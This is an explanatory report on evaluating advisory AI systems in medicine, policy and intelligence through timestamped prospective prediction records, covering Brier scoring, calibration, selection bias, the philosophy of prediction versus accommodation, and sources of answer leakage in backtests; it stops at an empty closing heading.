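# Judging AI advice by timestamped prediction records in medicine, policy and intelligence

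## What a prospective prediction record is

A prospective prediction record, which some writers call a timestamped ledger, is a complete log of predictions that its keeper registers and timestamps before anyone knows the outcomes, then scores afterwards. Meteorologists and the organisers of forecasting tournaments have kept such records for decades, and medical researchers follow a related practice when they register a clinical trial before enrolling patients. More recently, researchers have begun to keep them for AI. This report is about how much weight such a record should carry when hospitals, ministries and intelligence agencies judge advisory AI systems, which inform human decisions but do not carry them out.

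### What advisory systems do

In 2026, 81 per cent of US physicians used AI in their practices, up from 38 per cent in 2023, according to the American Medical Association (AMA) article *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. One AI tool, OpenEvidence, answers doctors' clinical questions. Its makers estimate that 40 per cent of US doctors use it daily, according to the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*.

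For policy work, the British Department for Business and Trade has built DBT Assist. One of the tool's functions checks submissions, the papers in which officials put a decision to a minister. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) quotes a policy adviser who liked how this function "challenges the clarity of argument and evidence bases".

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) plans to give its analysts AI "coworkers" that will help draft key judgments, the central conclusions of an intelligence report. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced the plan in April 2026 and said the agency had recently used AI to generate a whole report for the first time (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). No human took part in writing that report, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026).

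Some of these outputs are closer to predictions than others. The OECD's *AI in Government* reports that Sweden's National Financial Management Authority uses machine learning to improve its GDP forecasts, which anyone can compare with the published figures. Nobody can score a comment that a submission's evidence looks thin until someone turns it into a claim about what will happen.

Some AI systems only make forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog essay from July 2026, describes one from a company called FutureSearch that estimated the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. The system read web pages for five minutes, charged $8 and gave a probability of 7 per cent, citing 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster (a person selected for a top record in past forecasting tournaments)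 gave 5 to 10 per cent. Their agreement is weak evidence, since all three may rely on the same reports and share the same mistake. The infection figures for 2040, fourteen years away, will settle the question.

### Testing on the past and on the future

Most of the evidence for advisory systems comes from retrospective tests, which use cases whose outcomes the testers could already look up. For example, Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, built a model that estimates the chance that a patient leaving a hospital in Taiwan will be readmitted there within 30 days. They fitted it to 19,890 discharges from 2017 and tested it on 21,081 from 2018. Given one randomly chosen patient who came back and one who did not, the model assigns the higher risk to the returning patient about 82 per cent of the time. The hospital's existing rule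 for flagging high-risk patients managed about 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Po and colleagues fixed the model's settings before they examined the 2018 outcomes, but a reader has only their word for the order of events. Manifund's *PRML*, a funding pitch for a tool that would timestamp such choices, points out that researchers write down the pass mark, the metric and the dataset in the same document as the result. Most of them haven't cheated, but nothing in the document shows that they made these choices before seeing the result.

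A backtest is a retrospective test that tries to restrict the system to what people knew at a chosen past date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. One asked whether the first estimate of British GDP growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6 per cent first published for the previous quarter. The answer came out on 13 August, but the AI agents could search only an archive and screened web pages from before July. A backtest is always at risk of leakage, which is any route by which information about the outcome reaches the system or the test design before the prediction.

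In a prospective record, predictions are made before the outcome exists, so the outcome cannot leak into them. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes ForecastBench, a public benchmark that works this way. It gives AI models 500 questions about the future every two weeks. Its organisers never let a model added later answer questions that have already resolved.

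A prediction record needs more than a date beside each prediction. *BMMS* (2026), a study of language models' compliance with policies, defines a registration as "a timestamped record a third party can verify was not altered afterwards". The researchers acknowledge that their own predictions did not qualify because, although they wrote them into their analysis code before the runs, no outsider could confirm this.

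The log also has to be complete. *Foresight Arena* (2026) warns that whoever controls a log can report the successes and suppress the rest. Gaps can also make a system look better than it is when nobody intends to mislead. In the test by Wang and colleagues, two OpenAI models declined some questions, mostly political ones, and the researchers disclosed that they scored each run on the questions it had answered. If a log omitted the refusals without saying so, readers couldn't tell whether a system was cautious or selective.

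A prospective prediction record must also identify exactly what made each prediction. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports a retrospective test and says that a stronger test would timestamp the model's weights, prompts, inputs and forecasts. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review of automated investing, proposes a public log that its keeper can add to but not alter, with a new cohort of predictions starting at every model update. Without that rule, a new version would be credited with an older version's track record.

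### One complete entry

The hospital, system and patient below are invented. The record's fields resemble those in working logs. For example, *AIMM* (2025), a system for detecting stock-market manipulation, stores the time, model version and run number with each risk score.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Readmission model, version 3.2 |
| Registered | 1 December 2026, 14:05 UTC, with a copy lodged outside the hospital |
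| Case | Patient 0417, leaving hospital the same day |
| Prediction | 30% chance of readmission within 30 days |
| Resolution rule | "Yes" if the patient has an unplanned overnight admission, for any cause, at any hospital in the region. Planned admissions do not count. Death without readmission counts as "no". |
| Window closes | 31 December 2026 |
| Ruling due | 31 January 2027, to allow for late paperwork |
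| Outcome and score | Blank until the ruling |

Resolution means deciding what the outcome was, using criteria fixed beforehand. The Taiwanese study shows why each criterion in the table is needed. Po and colleagues first reported a readmission rate of 9.7 per cent. An audit during revision found that this figure covered only days 15 to 30; the rate for the full 30 days was 20.8 per cent, and they had to rerun every later analysis. Their data did not distinguish planned readmissions from unplanned ones. When they excluded patients whose original stay was labelled "planned" and refitted the model, its score in the ranking test fell from 82 per cent to 73. The data also left out readmissions to other hospitals, and the study counted 128 patients who died within 30 days without a recorded readmission as not readmitted.

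Once someone has ruled on whether the event happened, scoring the prediction is simple. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

- If the patient stays out of hospital: (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09.
- If the patient returns: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49.

A forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.25 every time. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A system that estimates 30 per cent therefore can't improve its expected score by reporting a higher or lower figure.

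A score of 0.49 on this entry would not show that the system was wrong, because three in ten of the patients it puts at 30 per cent should come back. If they do, all the entries at 30 per cent will average 0.21 (seven tenths of 0.09 plus three tenths of 0.49). Calibration is the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and it cannot be judged from a single case.

The average also needs a baseline, a simple or already available forecast that the system must beat to add anything. In *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility*, Alkayali, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that 16.3 per cent of 617,841 discharges from the Mayo Clinic's hospitals led to readmission within 30 days. Giving every patient a 16.3 per cent risk would produce a Brier score of about 0.136. Their model scored 0.107 in a retrospective test, a real gain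 but a much smaller one than a comparison with 0.25 would suggest.

### Where the practice comes from

Weather forecasters met most of these problems early. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps reported that his tornado forecasts had been right more than 96 per cent of the time, and a critic replied that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98 per cent of the time. In 1950 Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed what is now called the Brier score for checking forecasts stated as probabilities.

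The psychologist Philip Tetlock applied the method to politics. From the 1980s he collected experts' probabilities for political and economic events and scored them against what happened. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that many of the experts barely beat crude baselines. In 2011 the research agency of the US intelligence services opened a forecasting tournament, which was won by a team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, whose best performers gave rise to the term "superforecaster". Britain followed with an internal tournament, Cosmic Bazaar. In its first year it drew more than 10,000 forecasts from 1,300 people in 41 government departments and several allied countries, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call tournaments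 "misaligned" with the goal of useful forecasts about human extinction, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly and the stakes are extreme.

Registration in medicine arose from a different concern, that trials with disappointing results went unpublished or that investigators replaced the outcome they had planned to measure with one that looked better. From 2005 the leading medical journals refused to publish new trials unless the investigators had entered them in a public registry before enrolling patients. A registry entry contains no probability and nobody scores it, but like a forecasting record, it is a public commitment made early enough that others can see a later failure.

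### How strong a claim

People who favour prospective records for AI can mean quite different things by it, and the Taiwanese readmission model helps to separate them.

On the strongest reading, prospective records should be the only standard. A hospital would then ignore the 2018 results, and any newly released model would have no evidence behind it until its first predictions resolved. On a more moderate reading, they should be the main standard. Evaluators would still use retrospective tests to choose which systems to try, but would trust the record where the two disagreed. On the weakest reading, every system would need a record, but a good record would not be enough, because some other kind of study might matter more.

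Evaluators who distrust backtests lean towards the stronger readings. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call running a system on unresolved questions, waiting, and then scoring it the "gold standard". But they also call this impractical for rapid evaluation and suggest repairs to backtests, which suggests they don't think only live records count. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment is stricter, though he has a commercial interest because the company sells superforecasters' predictions. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, he would treat strong claims that AI has overtaken superforecasters as hypotheses until people and AI systems forecast the same questions at the same time, with the same information and rules.

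Builders need results sooner than live questions can provide them. Wang and colleagues complain that with live questions every cycle of evaluation "is gated by the calendar", and that scores from different periods are not comparable because the questions differ. *Programming Prescience* (2026) reports interviews with people who make forecasting bots. One estimated that a rigorous backtest, which uses questions already resolved, takes about 100 questions at roughly a dollar each, cheap enough to repeat after every change to the bot. Another conceded that in such tests a bot is often "taking in information from the future". How much this matters depends on whether a good backtest predicts live performance, which *FinForesight* (2026) describes as still unclear across financial tasks. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a backtest in astronomy and also leaves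 200 questions to be scored in 2031.

Clinical researchers tend towards the weakest reading because they rank randomised trials above accuracy. Their preference has little to do with leakage; a doctor wants to know whether patients do better when the advice is available. Po and colleagues want to put their model through a silent trial, in which it runs on live patients while the staff who treat them cannot see its output. That would produce a prospective record. They then want controlled testing of the nursing care that the model would trigger, since ranking patients by risk does not identify which of them that care would help. Alkayali and colleagues met the same limit when they estimated how many patients a hospital must treat to prevent one readmission. They had to assume, based on other studies, that the extra care cuts readmissions by a fifth, because they could not have derived that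 figure from predictions about who will come back, however many they had or however well those predictions scored.

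## Why a prediction made in advance counts for more

The case for prospective records assumes that a correct prediction made before the outcome is better evidence than a match found afterwards. Philosophers of science have argued about this since the nineteenth century. They call fitting a theory to known facts "accommodation". "Predictivism" is the view that facts support a theory more strongly when it predicted them than when it accommodated them.

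The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate over whether advance predictions count for more to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and that scientists should not make much of them. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought people believe in it because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, and that this reason adds the extra support, so a pure guess gains no support from being made in advance.

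### Maher's coin tosses

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, defended predictivism with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 tosses of a normal-looking coin, then lists the results and predicts heads for the 100th. Another person predicts all 100 results before the first toss, ending with heads, and the first 99 predictions prove correct. Both lists match the same 99 tosses, yet the people Maher asked put the chance of heads on the last toss at about a half in the first case and close to certainty in the second.

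Someone who guesses has one chance in 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹, of getting 99 coin tosses right. Suppose a sceptic starts out believing there is only one chance in a trillion that the second person has a reliable way of predicting the coin. After 99 correct predictions, the sceptic should think a reliable method about 6 × 10¹⁷ times as likely as luck. The first person's 99 matches don't change the sceptic's opinion, because reading back results one has just watched doesn't require a way of predicting them.

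Maher proved the result within probability theory, but only under certain conditions, one of which is that the observer is unsure how reliable the method is. In both cases, the last toss has an even chance of matching if the observer knows that the person is guessing, and is certain to match if the observer knows that the method is perfect. The order of events matters only because it gives an unsure observer evidence about the method.

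The philosopher Marc Lange altered the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails. Now it hardly matters whether the person predicted the tosses or watched them, because anyone can see the pattern and continue it.

Maher also cited the case of the chemist Dmitri Mendeleyev, who in 1871 used his periodic table of the 62 known elements to describe three that nobody had discovered. Chemists were sceptical until two of the three were found, and then they expected the third. Two more elements added little to the evidence from the first 62, so Maher concluded that the successful predictions had impressed chemists. Historians disagree about this, and Douglas and Magnus (2013), who survey the debate in *State of the field*, judge it unclear whether the new elements or the table's fit with familiar chemistry persuaded chemists.

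### Does timing matter in itself?

Strong predictivism holds that prediction is in itself better than accommodation, which means fitting a theory to a result that is already known. Weak predictivism holds that prediction is a sign of something else that matters, such as a reliable method or a theory that nobody has adjusted to fit the answer. The two views differ over a system that gives the same forecast, from the same information, the day before an event and the day after it. A strong predictivist would treat the earlier forecast as better evidence of the system's skill, while a weak predictivist would treat the two as equally good if news of the event verifiably never reached the system.

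A common objection to the strong view is that old evidence can be excellent. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain, yet the drift was strong evidence for Einstein's general relativity. For this reason Mayo (2018), a philosopher of statistics, calls it "untenable" to require that evidence be new. But the example refutes only the extreme view that old evidence counts for nothing. As Maher pointed out about similar cases, a predictivist can accept that known facts support a theory and still hold that new ones would have supported it more.

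An example from the philosopher Colin Howson is a stronger objection to the view that predictions made in advance count for more. Someone draws a large number of tickets at random from an urn, putting each one back, and finds that 30 per cent are black. They conclude that about 30 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black. They built this hypothesis from the data, and the same data support it very well. If someone else had guessed 30 per cent beforehand, with no information about the urn, the draws would support that guess no better.

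Roger White defends a version of the strong view by comparing a theorist to an archer. Hitting the target is evidence of good aim, and even fully informed scientists never know exactly how good their aim is, so a successful prediction always gives them more evidence of it. But this advantage arises because the theorist did not use the answer, so a success with old data that the theorist had verifiably not used would be just as informative. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall denies that the order of theory and evidence matters at all, and argues that Maher's account is a less well formulated version of his own.

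Strong predictivism therefore gives little reason to prefer a prospective record, but weak predictivism, which even White calls uncontroversial, gives a good reason. How much the date matters then depends on what it rules out and whether anything else could rule that out too.

### Overfitting and severe tests

Making a prediction before the outcomes are known rules out overfitting to the test cases. Any dataset contains noise, accidents of the sample that will not recur. A model that follows the noise too closely fits the old cases better but usually predicts new ones worse. Overfitting is hard to avoid because most statistical methods will find some pattern even where no relationship exists, according to a lecture at Carnegie Mellon.

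Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation, or building a theory to fit data already in hand, is a fault only when the method fails to guard against overfitting. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory from the first part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If both arrive at the same theory, Penny's success is no reason to prefer hers.

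Penny's successful prediction is also no reason to prefer her theory if an observer can check both theories for overfitting directly. Hitchcock and Sober do this with the Akaike Information Criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data. Their version is the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose Annie's model has 12 parameters and a log probability of −95, while Penny's has 3 and a log probability of −100. Annie's fits better, but it scores −107 and Penny's scores −103, so Penny's should predict better. Anyone who knows these scores learns nothing more from hearing who predicted what. Penny's success matters when the observer cannot see the theories or does not know how the scientists built them.

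A hospital that buys an AI system is usually in that position, because it rarely knows what the developer trained the system on or how many earlier versions there were. Counting parameters would not help much either, because some large models fit noisy data exactly and still predict new cases well. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses this puzzle as "benign" overfitting.

Mayo emphasizes how hard a test is to pass. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it fits the data and the fit would very probably have been worse if the hypothesis were false. Accommodation can meet this standard. Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, recalls finding a dent in her 1976 Camaro and searching nearby for a car whose tail fin matched it. The police had the suspect drive back and reverse into the Camaro again. The fin fitted perfectly and had silver paint chips on it.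 Mayo had used the dent to find the culprit, but the wrong car would hardly have fitted so well.

*How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (Mayo, 2008) gives another example. Researchers compare breast-fed and bottle-fed children on 20 measures of health and behaviour, and report only the most striking difference. On any single measure, a difference that large would appear by chance 5 per cent of the time. If there are no real differences and the measures are independent, the chance of finding at least one that large is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The same result would have been much better evidence if the researchers had named that measure beforehand.

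Hitchcock and Sober doubted that the same definition of severity could be used to approve of careful measurement and condemn this kind of hunting. Mayo replied that it can, provided one judges the whole procedure, including the other results the researchers might have reported. This requires knowing the procedure, which a published score does not reveal.

### The best of 20 versions

AI developers face the same problem when they choose between versions of a system. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a diagnostic model, each of which would be right about 80 per cent of patients in the long run. The developer tests them all on one old dataset of 400 patients. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. About two thirds of the versions will score between 78 and 82 per cent. The highest-scoring version will score,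 on average, 1.87 standard errors above its true level, or about 83.7 per cent. With new patients, it will be right about 80 per cent of the time.

The figure of 1.87 is the average value of the largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. This average grows slowly as the developer tries more versions.

| Versions tried | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | Average score of the best, if all are truly at 80% |
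|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 82.3% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 83.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 85.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 86.5% |

In practice the excess is often smaller, because versions tested on the same patients tend to make the same mistakes. If the chance errors in their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the excess for 20 versions falls from 1.87 standard errors to 1.32. A bigger dataset also reduces the excess, and with 10,000 patients and independent errors, the best of 20 versions would score only about 0.75 of a percentage point too high.

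The developer makes an honest mistake by reporting the top version's score as an estimate of how it will perform. Picking that version does no harm when all 20 are equally good. The top score can mislead in the same way if 20 teams each test one system on a public dataset and readers hear only about the winner.

A live test removes this excess because the developer has to choose a version before the new outcomes exist. A locked set of old cases can do the same if the developer chooses the version first and scores it only once. If the developer looks at the result, changes the system and tests it again on the same cases, the excess starts to return.

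If evaluators could rule out leakage and selection by other means, a retrospective test on comparable cases would count for as much as a live one. The Taiwanese readmission model comes fairly close to meeting this condition. If Po and colleagues had deposited its settings with an outsider before looking at the 2018 outcomes, readers would have had little reason to worry about selection. Such assurances are much harder to give for a language model, because its training data may have included reports of the outcomes.

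### What only a live test shows

Old cases may also no longer be comparable to new ones. Vincelli (2016), writing for actuaries, pictures a model's performance across different settings as a curve with a peak. The modeller chooses the settings at the peak for past data. When conditions change, the curve can move up, down, left or right, and the chosen settings do worse in every case except a move up. The four moves need not be equally likely, but this is why a model tuned to past data will tend to do worse on new cases even if its developer made no mistakes.

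A hospital that adopted the Taiwanese model in December 2026 would be relying on data from patients in 2017 and 2018. Treatments, discharge policies and record-keeping may all have changed since then. A live test uses current patients and records, whereas a retrospective test cannot include cases from after a change that has only just happened. This advantage depends on how quickly the outcomes arrive. Results for 30-day readmissions reflect conditions a month or two ago, but by the time ten-year forecasts can be checked, the system that made them has probably long since been replaced.

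### What an early date does not exclude

Predictions made in advance can still be right by luck. If 1,000 people each guess the answers to ten questions, with an even chance of getting each one right, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. UMass' *Learning and overfitting* (2014), a set of lecture notes, lists mutual funds that beat the market among its "amazing facts". The best-of-20 problem also affects comparisons of live records. A ministry that picks the top performer from 20 equally good suppliers should expect the winner's record to overstate its accuracy by the same 1.87 standard errors, if the suppliers' errors are independent. Only forecasts made after the ministry has chosen will give a fair estimate of the winner's accuracy.

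Easy questions also produce good records. Finley's critic could have earned one by registering "no tornado" every day. In Mayo's terms, this is not a severe test, because a forecaster with no skill would probably pass it too. Vague predictions have the same weakness, and Mayo gives astrology as an example.

A system can also copy its forecasts, for instance from a market price. Its record will then be accurate, and it may be useful to someone without access to the market, but the skill belongs to the traders. Similarly, Maher's second person might have copied the list of tosses from somebody else, who would be the one worth consulting.

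A forecaster may already know the answer when a prediction is timestamped. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly runs an experiment, adjusts a theory to fit the result and then publicly "predicts" it. A forecaster could do something similar whenever an event has taken place but the official figure is not yet out. A forecaster could also register many predictions and publish only the accurate ones.

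Advance prediction also creates a risk that old data largely avoid. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that data are less likely to be fabricated or manipulated when a theory is built to fit them than when it predicts them. People who have publicly committed to a forecast have a motive to see it come true. If a hospital has recorded a prediction that a patient is at high risk of readmission, its staff may be tempted to classify a doubtful overnight stay as an unplanned readmission. Whoever classifies the stay should therefore not know what the system predicted.

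## Checking a retrospective test for leaked answers

Suppose a company offers a ministry an AI adviser and shows that it would have predicted last year's events well. Before relying on that backtest, the ministry should check whether the answers could have reached the system. Answers can leak through its training data, the web pages it searches or the choice of questions. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from public forecasting questions, but answers can leak in the same ways whenever a language model is tested on past cases.

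### Training data and knowledge cutoffs

A language model trained on text from after an event may recall the result. Testers therefore prefer questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data supposedly end. Developers publish this date to warn users that the model may be unreliable about later events, and Paleka and colleagues caution against treating it as a guarantee that the training data include nothing later. The date may apply only to the main stage of training, while the user feedback that developers collect afterwards contains some information about newer events. Some developers, such as Mistral, publish no cutoff date.

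Paleka and colleagues tested an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o for knowledge of events after its official cutoff of October 2023. The model responded that it had no such knowledge. But when the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November, a date made public only on 8 November. The researchers could not confirm a leak, because a November visit was already under discussion in October and the exact day could have been a guess. The hidden instructions that a developer attaches to every conversation can also contain later news. Those for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

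The safest way to avoid leaked answers is to use only questions that resolved after the model's release, since developers rarely alter a model after that. An auditor still has to check the model's hidden instructions, which can change at any time. The next best choice is to leave a gap of a few months after the stated training cutoff, but developers now release models so soon after the cutoff that the two rules often select the same questions.

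An auditor can also check the scores for signs of memorised outcomes, for instance by running the model without search. Wang and colleagues did this with eight models on questions posed as of 1 July 2026. Most of the models came out after that date, so the release-date rule would have excluded them. The best had a Brier score of about 0.20, against 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time, and the researchers concluded that none appeared to have memorised the outcomes. The check is coarse, because a model that had memorised a fifth of the outcomes and answered 50 per cent on the rest would also score 0.20.

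Plotting a model's scores by the date each question resolved can reveal memorised answers, because they make the scores worsen abruptly after the model's training cutoff. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in two models. GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its January 2025 cutoff. If harder questions were the cause, both models' scores would have worsened at the same time.

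### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Questions newer than a model's cutoff are scarce, especially for the newest models. Some testers therefore use older questions and tell the model to answer as if it were an earlier date. Li and colleagues call this simulated ignorance and tested whether it works.

Li and colleagues gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. About 200 of the questions had resolved before any of the models' cutoffs, and the rest resolved after all of them. The researchers told the models to use only what was known before 1 January 2023. If the models could obey, they would do equally well on both sets. The instruction closed only 48 per cent of the gap between the sets. It closed 91 per cent of the gap for business questions, but 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that heavy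 press coverage fixes events such as elections more firmly in a model's memory. If so, the instruction is least reliable on the subjects that ministries and intelligence agencies care about most.

Human forecasters on Metaculus did almost equally well on both sets of questions, with Brier scores of 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer. The models' remaining gaps between the sets were six to eight times as large as the human gap, so harder questions probably explain only a small part of them.

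A comparison between two models also suggests that remembering answers improves scores. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data did not, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions newer than both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, with 0.21 against DeepSeek's 0.23, so it was not the weaker forecaster. Li and colleagues give DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. If the earlier date is right, DeepSeek had seen fewer of the answers, and the comparison understates how much remembering them helps.

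Some explanations revealed the leak. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash put the chance at 100 per cent and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratification votes. But about 98 per cent of explanations mentioned nothing after the pretended date, so an auditor can't rely on reading them. The models trained to reason at length mentioned later events least often, yet had the largest gaps (0.086 on the Brier scale, against 0.064 for the others).

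None of the prompt wordings Li and colleagues tried solved the problem, and they recommend dropping questions from before the cutoff. They did not test methods that remove knowledge from the model itself. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) point out in *HINDCAST* that other researchers have trained new models only on text from before a chosen date, including one whose text stops at 1930. This keeps later information out, but a ministry would be testing a different model from the one on sale.

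### Search engines with a date limit

Most forecasting systems search the web, so a backtest also has to keep them from seeing later pages, usually by setting the search engine's date limit. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited this limit on Google for 393 resolved Metaculus questions and on DuckDuckGo for 389 of them. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues set the limit to the day each question opened, fetched roughly 100 pages per question, and had a language model grade every page for information from after that day.

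| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing any later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that gives the answer outright | 41% | 55% |

A leak counts as major if it supports a strong inference about the answer. The model's grades are approximate. They matched human graders' exactly on 76 per cent of a sample of 134 pages, and most of the rest differed by one grade.

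The date limit fails because a search engine attaches one date to each address, while the page at that address can change. For a question opened in November 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google's results included a missile database first published in 2017, to which its editors had added launches up to 2023. They also included a 2016 article with a "related articles" box that mentioned a launch in December 2023. The date printed on a page can also be wrong. One page marked as last updated in 2020 described Finland joining NATO in 2023. Omissions can reveal the answer too. A timeline of relations between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and lists no war shows that there was none by 2024.

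The ranking of search results can leak answers even when nobody has edited the old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6" with a date limit of 2020 and got prominent results about American politics, although the date became politically significant only in 2021. Google ranks old pages with its current algorithm, which reflects what later turned out to matter.

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose training ended before the questions they used. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages, almost the same as with no pages (0.244), and 0.108 with only pages that contained major leaks. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers chose 93 questions for which at least one page gave the answer. In a real backtest, the model would also see about 70 clean pages alongside the five or so leaky ones. If leaks improved the score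 by this much on 41 per cent of questions and not at all on the rest, the average would improve by roughly 0.055, nearly the whole gap between the best and worst of the eight models that Wang and colleagues tested with search.

Recent questions are safer because pages have had less time to change. About 46 per cent of Google's pages contained later information for questions from 2021, and 27 per cent for those from 2025. Databases can also contain later information. In 2002 Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many financial databases no longer hold the original figures, so a test of economic forecasts should use the numbers as first published.

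### Questions that give the answer away

A model can sometimes work out the answer from the fact that a question is in the test. In 2021, a forecaster could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a tester in 2025 includes this question and uses only questions that have already resolved, the answer has to be "no", because nobody could have confirmed a "yes" before 2026. A model that knows the year of the test can therefore answer correctly without any information about her health.

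A test can also leak answers when one answer can arrive early and the other only at a deadline. A dataset by Halawi and colleagues (2024) contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024, so it could include "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" only if the answer was "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of that dataset consisted of questions that had resolved early, and that at least 10 per cent of another, by Tao and colleagues, was trivial for a similar reason. If a system would otherwise score 0.20 but the leak gives it the answers to a tenth of the questions, its score falls to 0.18. That is a modest change, but the gap between rival forecasters is often no larger.

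Writing the questions afterwards from news reports can also give away answers, because journalists mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues found that even simple classifiers could correctly answer more than 80 per cent of the yes-or-no questions in one such dataset. Some questions were so specific that nobody would have asked them beforehand, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Other questions are missing because reporters stop writing about a company when it shuts down. Nobody then generates a question about its revenue two quarters later, although a forecaster could have been asked that beforehand and the correct answer would have been zero. Hospital data can have a similar fault when a patient's outcome affects whether the case enters the test.

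To fix this, Paleka and colleagues would include a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test. The Sudan question could then not be used until 2036. Wang and colleagues look for events in calendars and news from before the forecast date and set thresholds by a fixed rule. Their question on British growth, for example, uses the previous quarter's figure as the threshold. They disclose that they could see the outcomes when they wrote some of their questions.

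### Two claims of human-level forecasting

In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, presented a forecasting system in the report *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. According to El Lahib and colleagues, its developers compared the system with human forecasters on resolved questions and relied on dates to keep later articles out of its searches. The developers also added a filter that discarded articles with obvious signs of later information.

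Paleka and colleagues find that this filter misses some leaks and that what it removes can also make the system look more accurate than it is. For example, an article might wrongly predict an election result and later be corrected by its editors. A forecaster at the time would have read the wrong prediction and might have believed it. The filter removes the whole article because of the correction, so the system never receives the evidence that would have misled it.

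The comparison with people was also weak because the human forecasts were online, where a system could copy them. Any test that takes its questions from a public platform has this problem. For example, people had been betting on one question about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and explaining their reasons, since May 2023. Nobody can now tell how good the system would have been without the leaks. The claim is mainly of historical interest, since today's models are far stronger and live tests now compare them with people directly.

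The AIA Forecaster, which the investment firm Bridgewater described in a 2025 technical report, was tested more carefully. Several agents search the news, and a supervising agent reconciles their forecasts. Its developers reported that it equalled superforecasters on questions from ForecastBench. According to *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), they also checked for leaks by having a language model read each finished forecast alongside the outcome, and they removed the responses it flagged. This check catches forecasts that cite later events. It is less likely to catch memorised outcomes, because the explanations in the experiment by Li and colleagues showed little sign of leakage.

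The developers therefore added a week of live forecasts on 64 questions, where no leak was possible. A check of that size can expose only severe inflation. If the squared error has a standard deviation of about 0.2 across questions, its average over 64 questions has a standard error of 0.2/√64, or 0.025. The check would detect inflation of 0.13, the worst case measured by El Lahib and colleagues, but would not reliably detect inflation of 0.02 or 0.03, which could decide whether a system equals superforecasters.

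### The case for backtesting anyway

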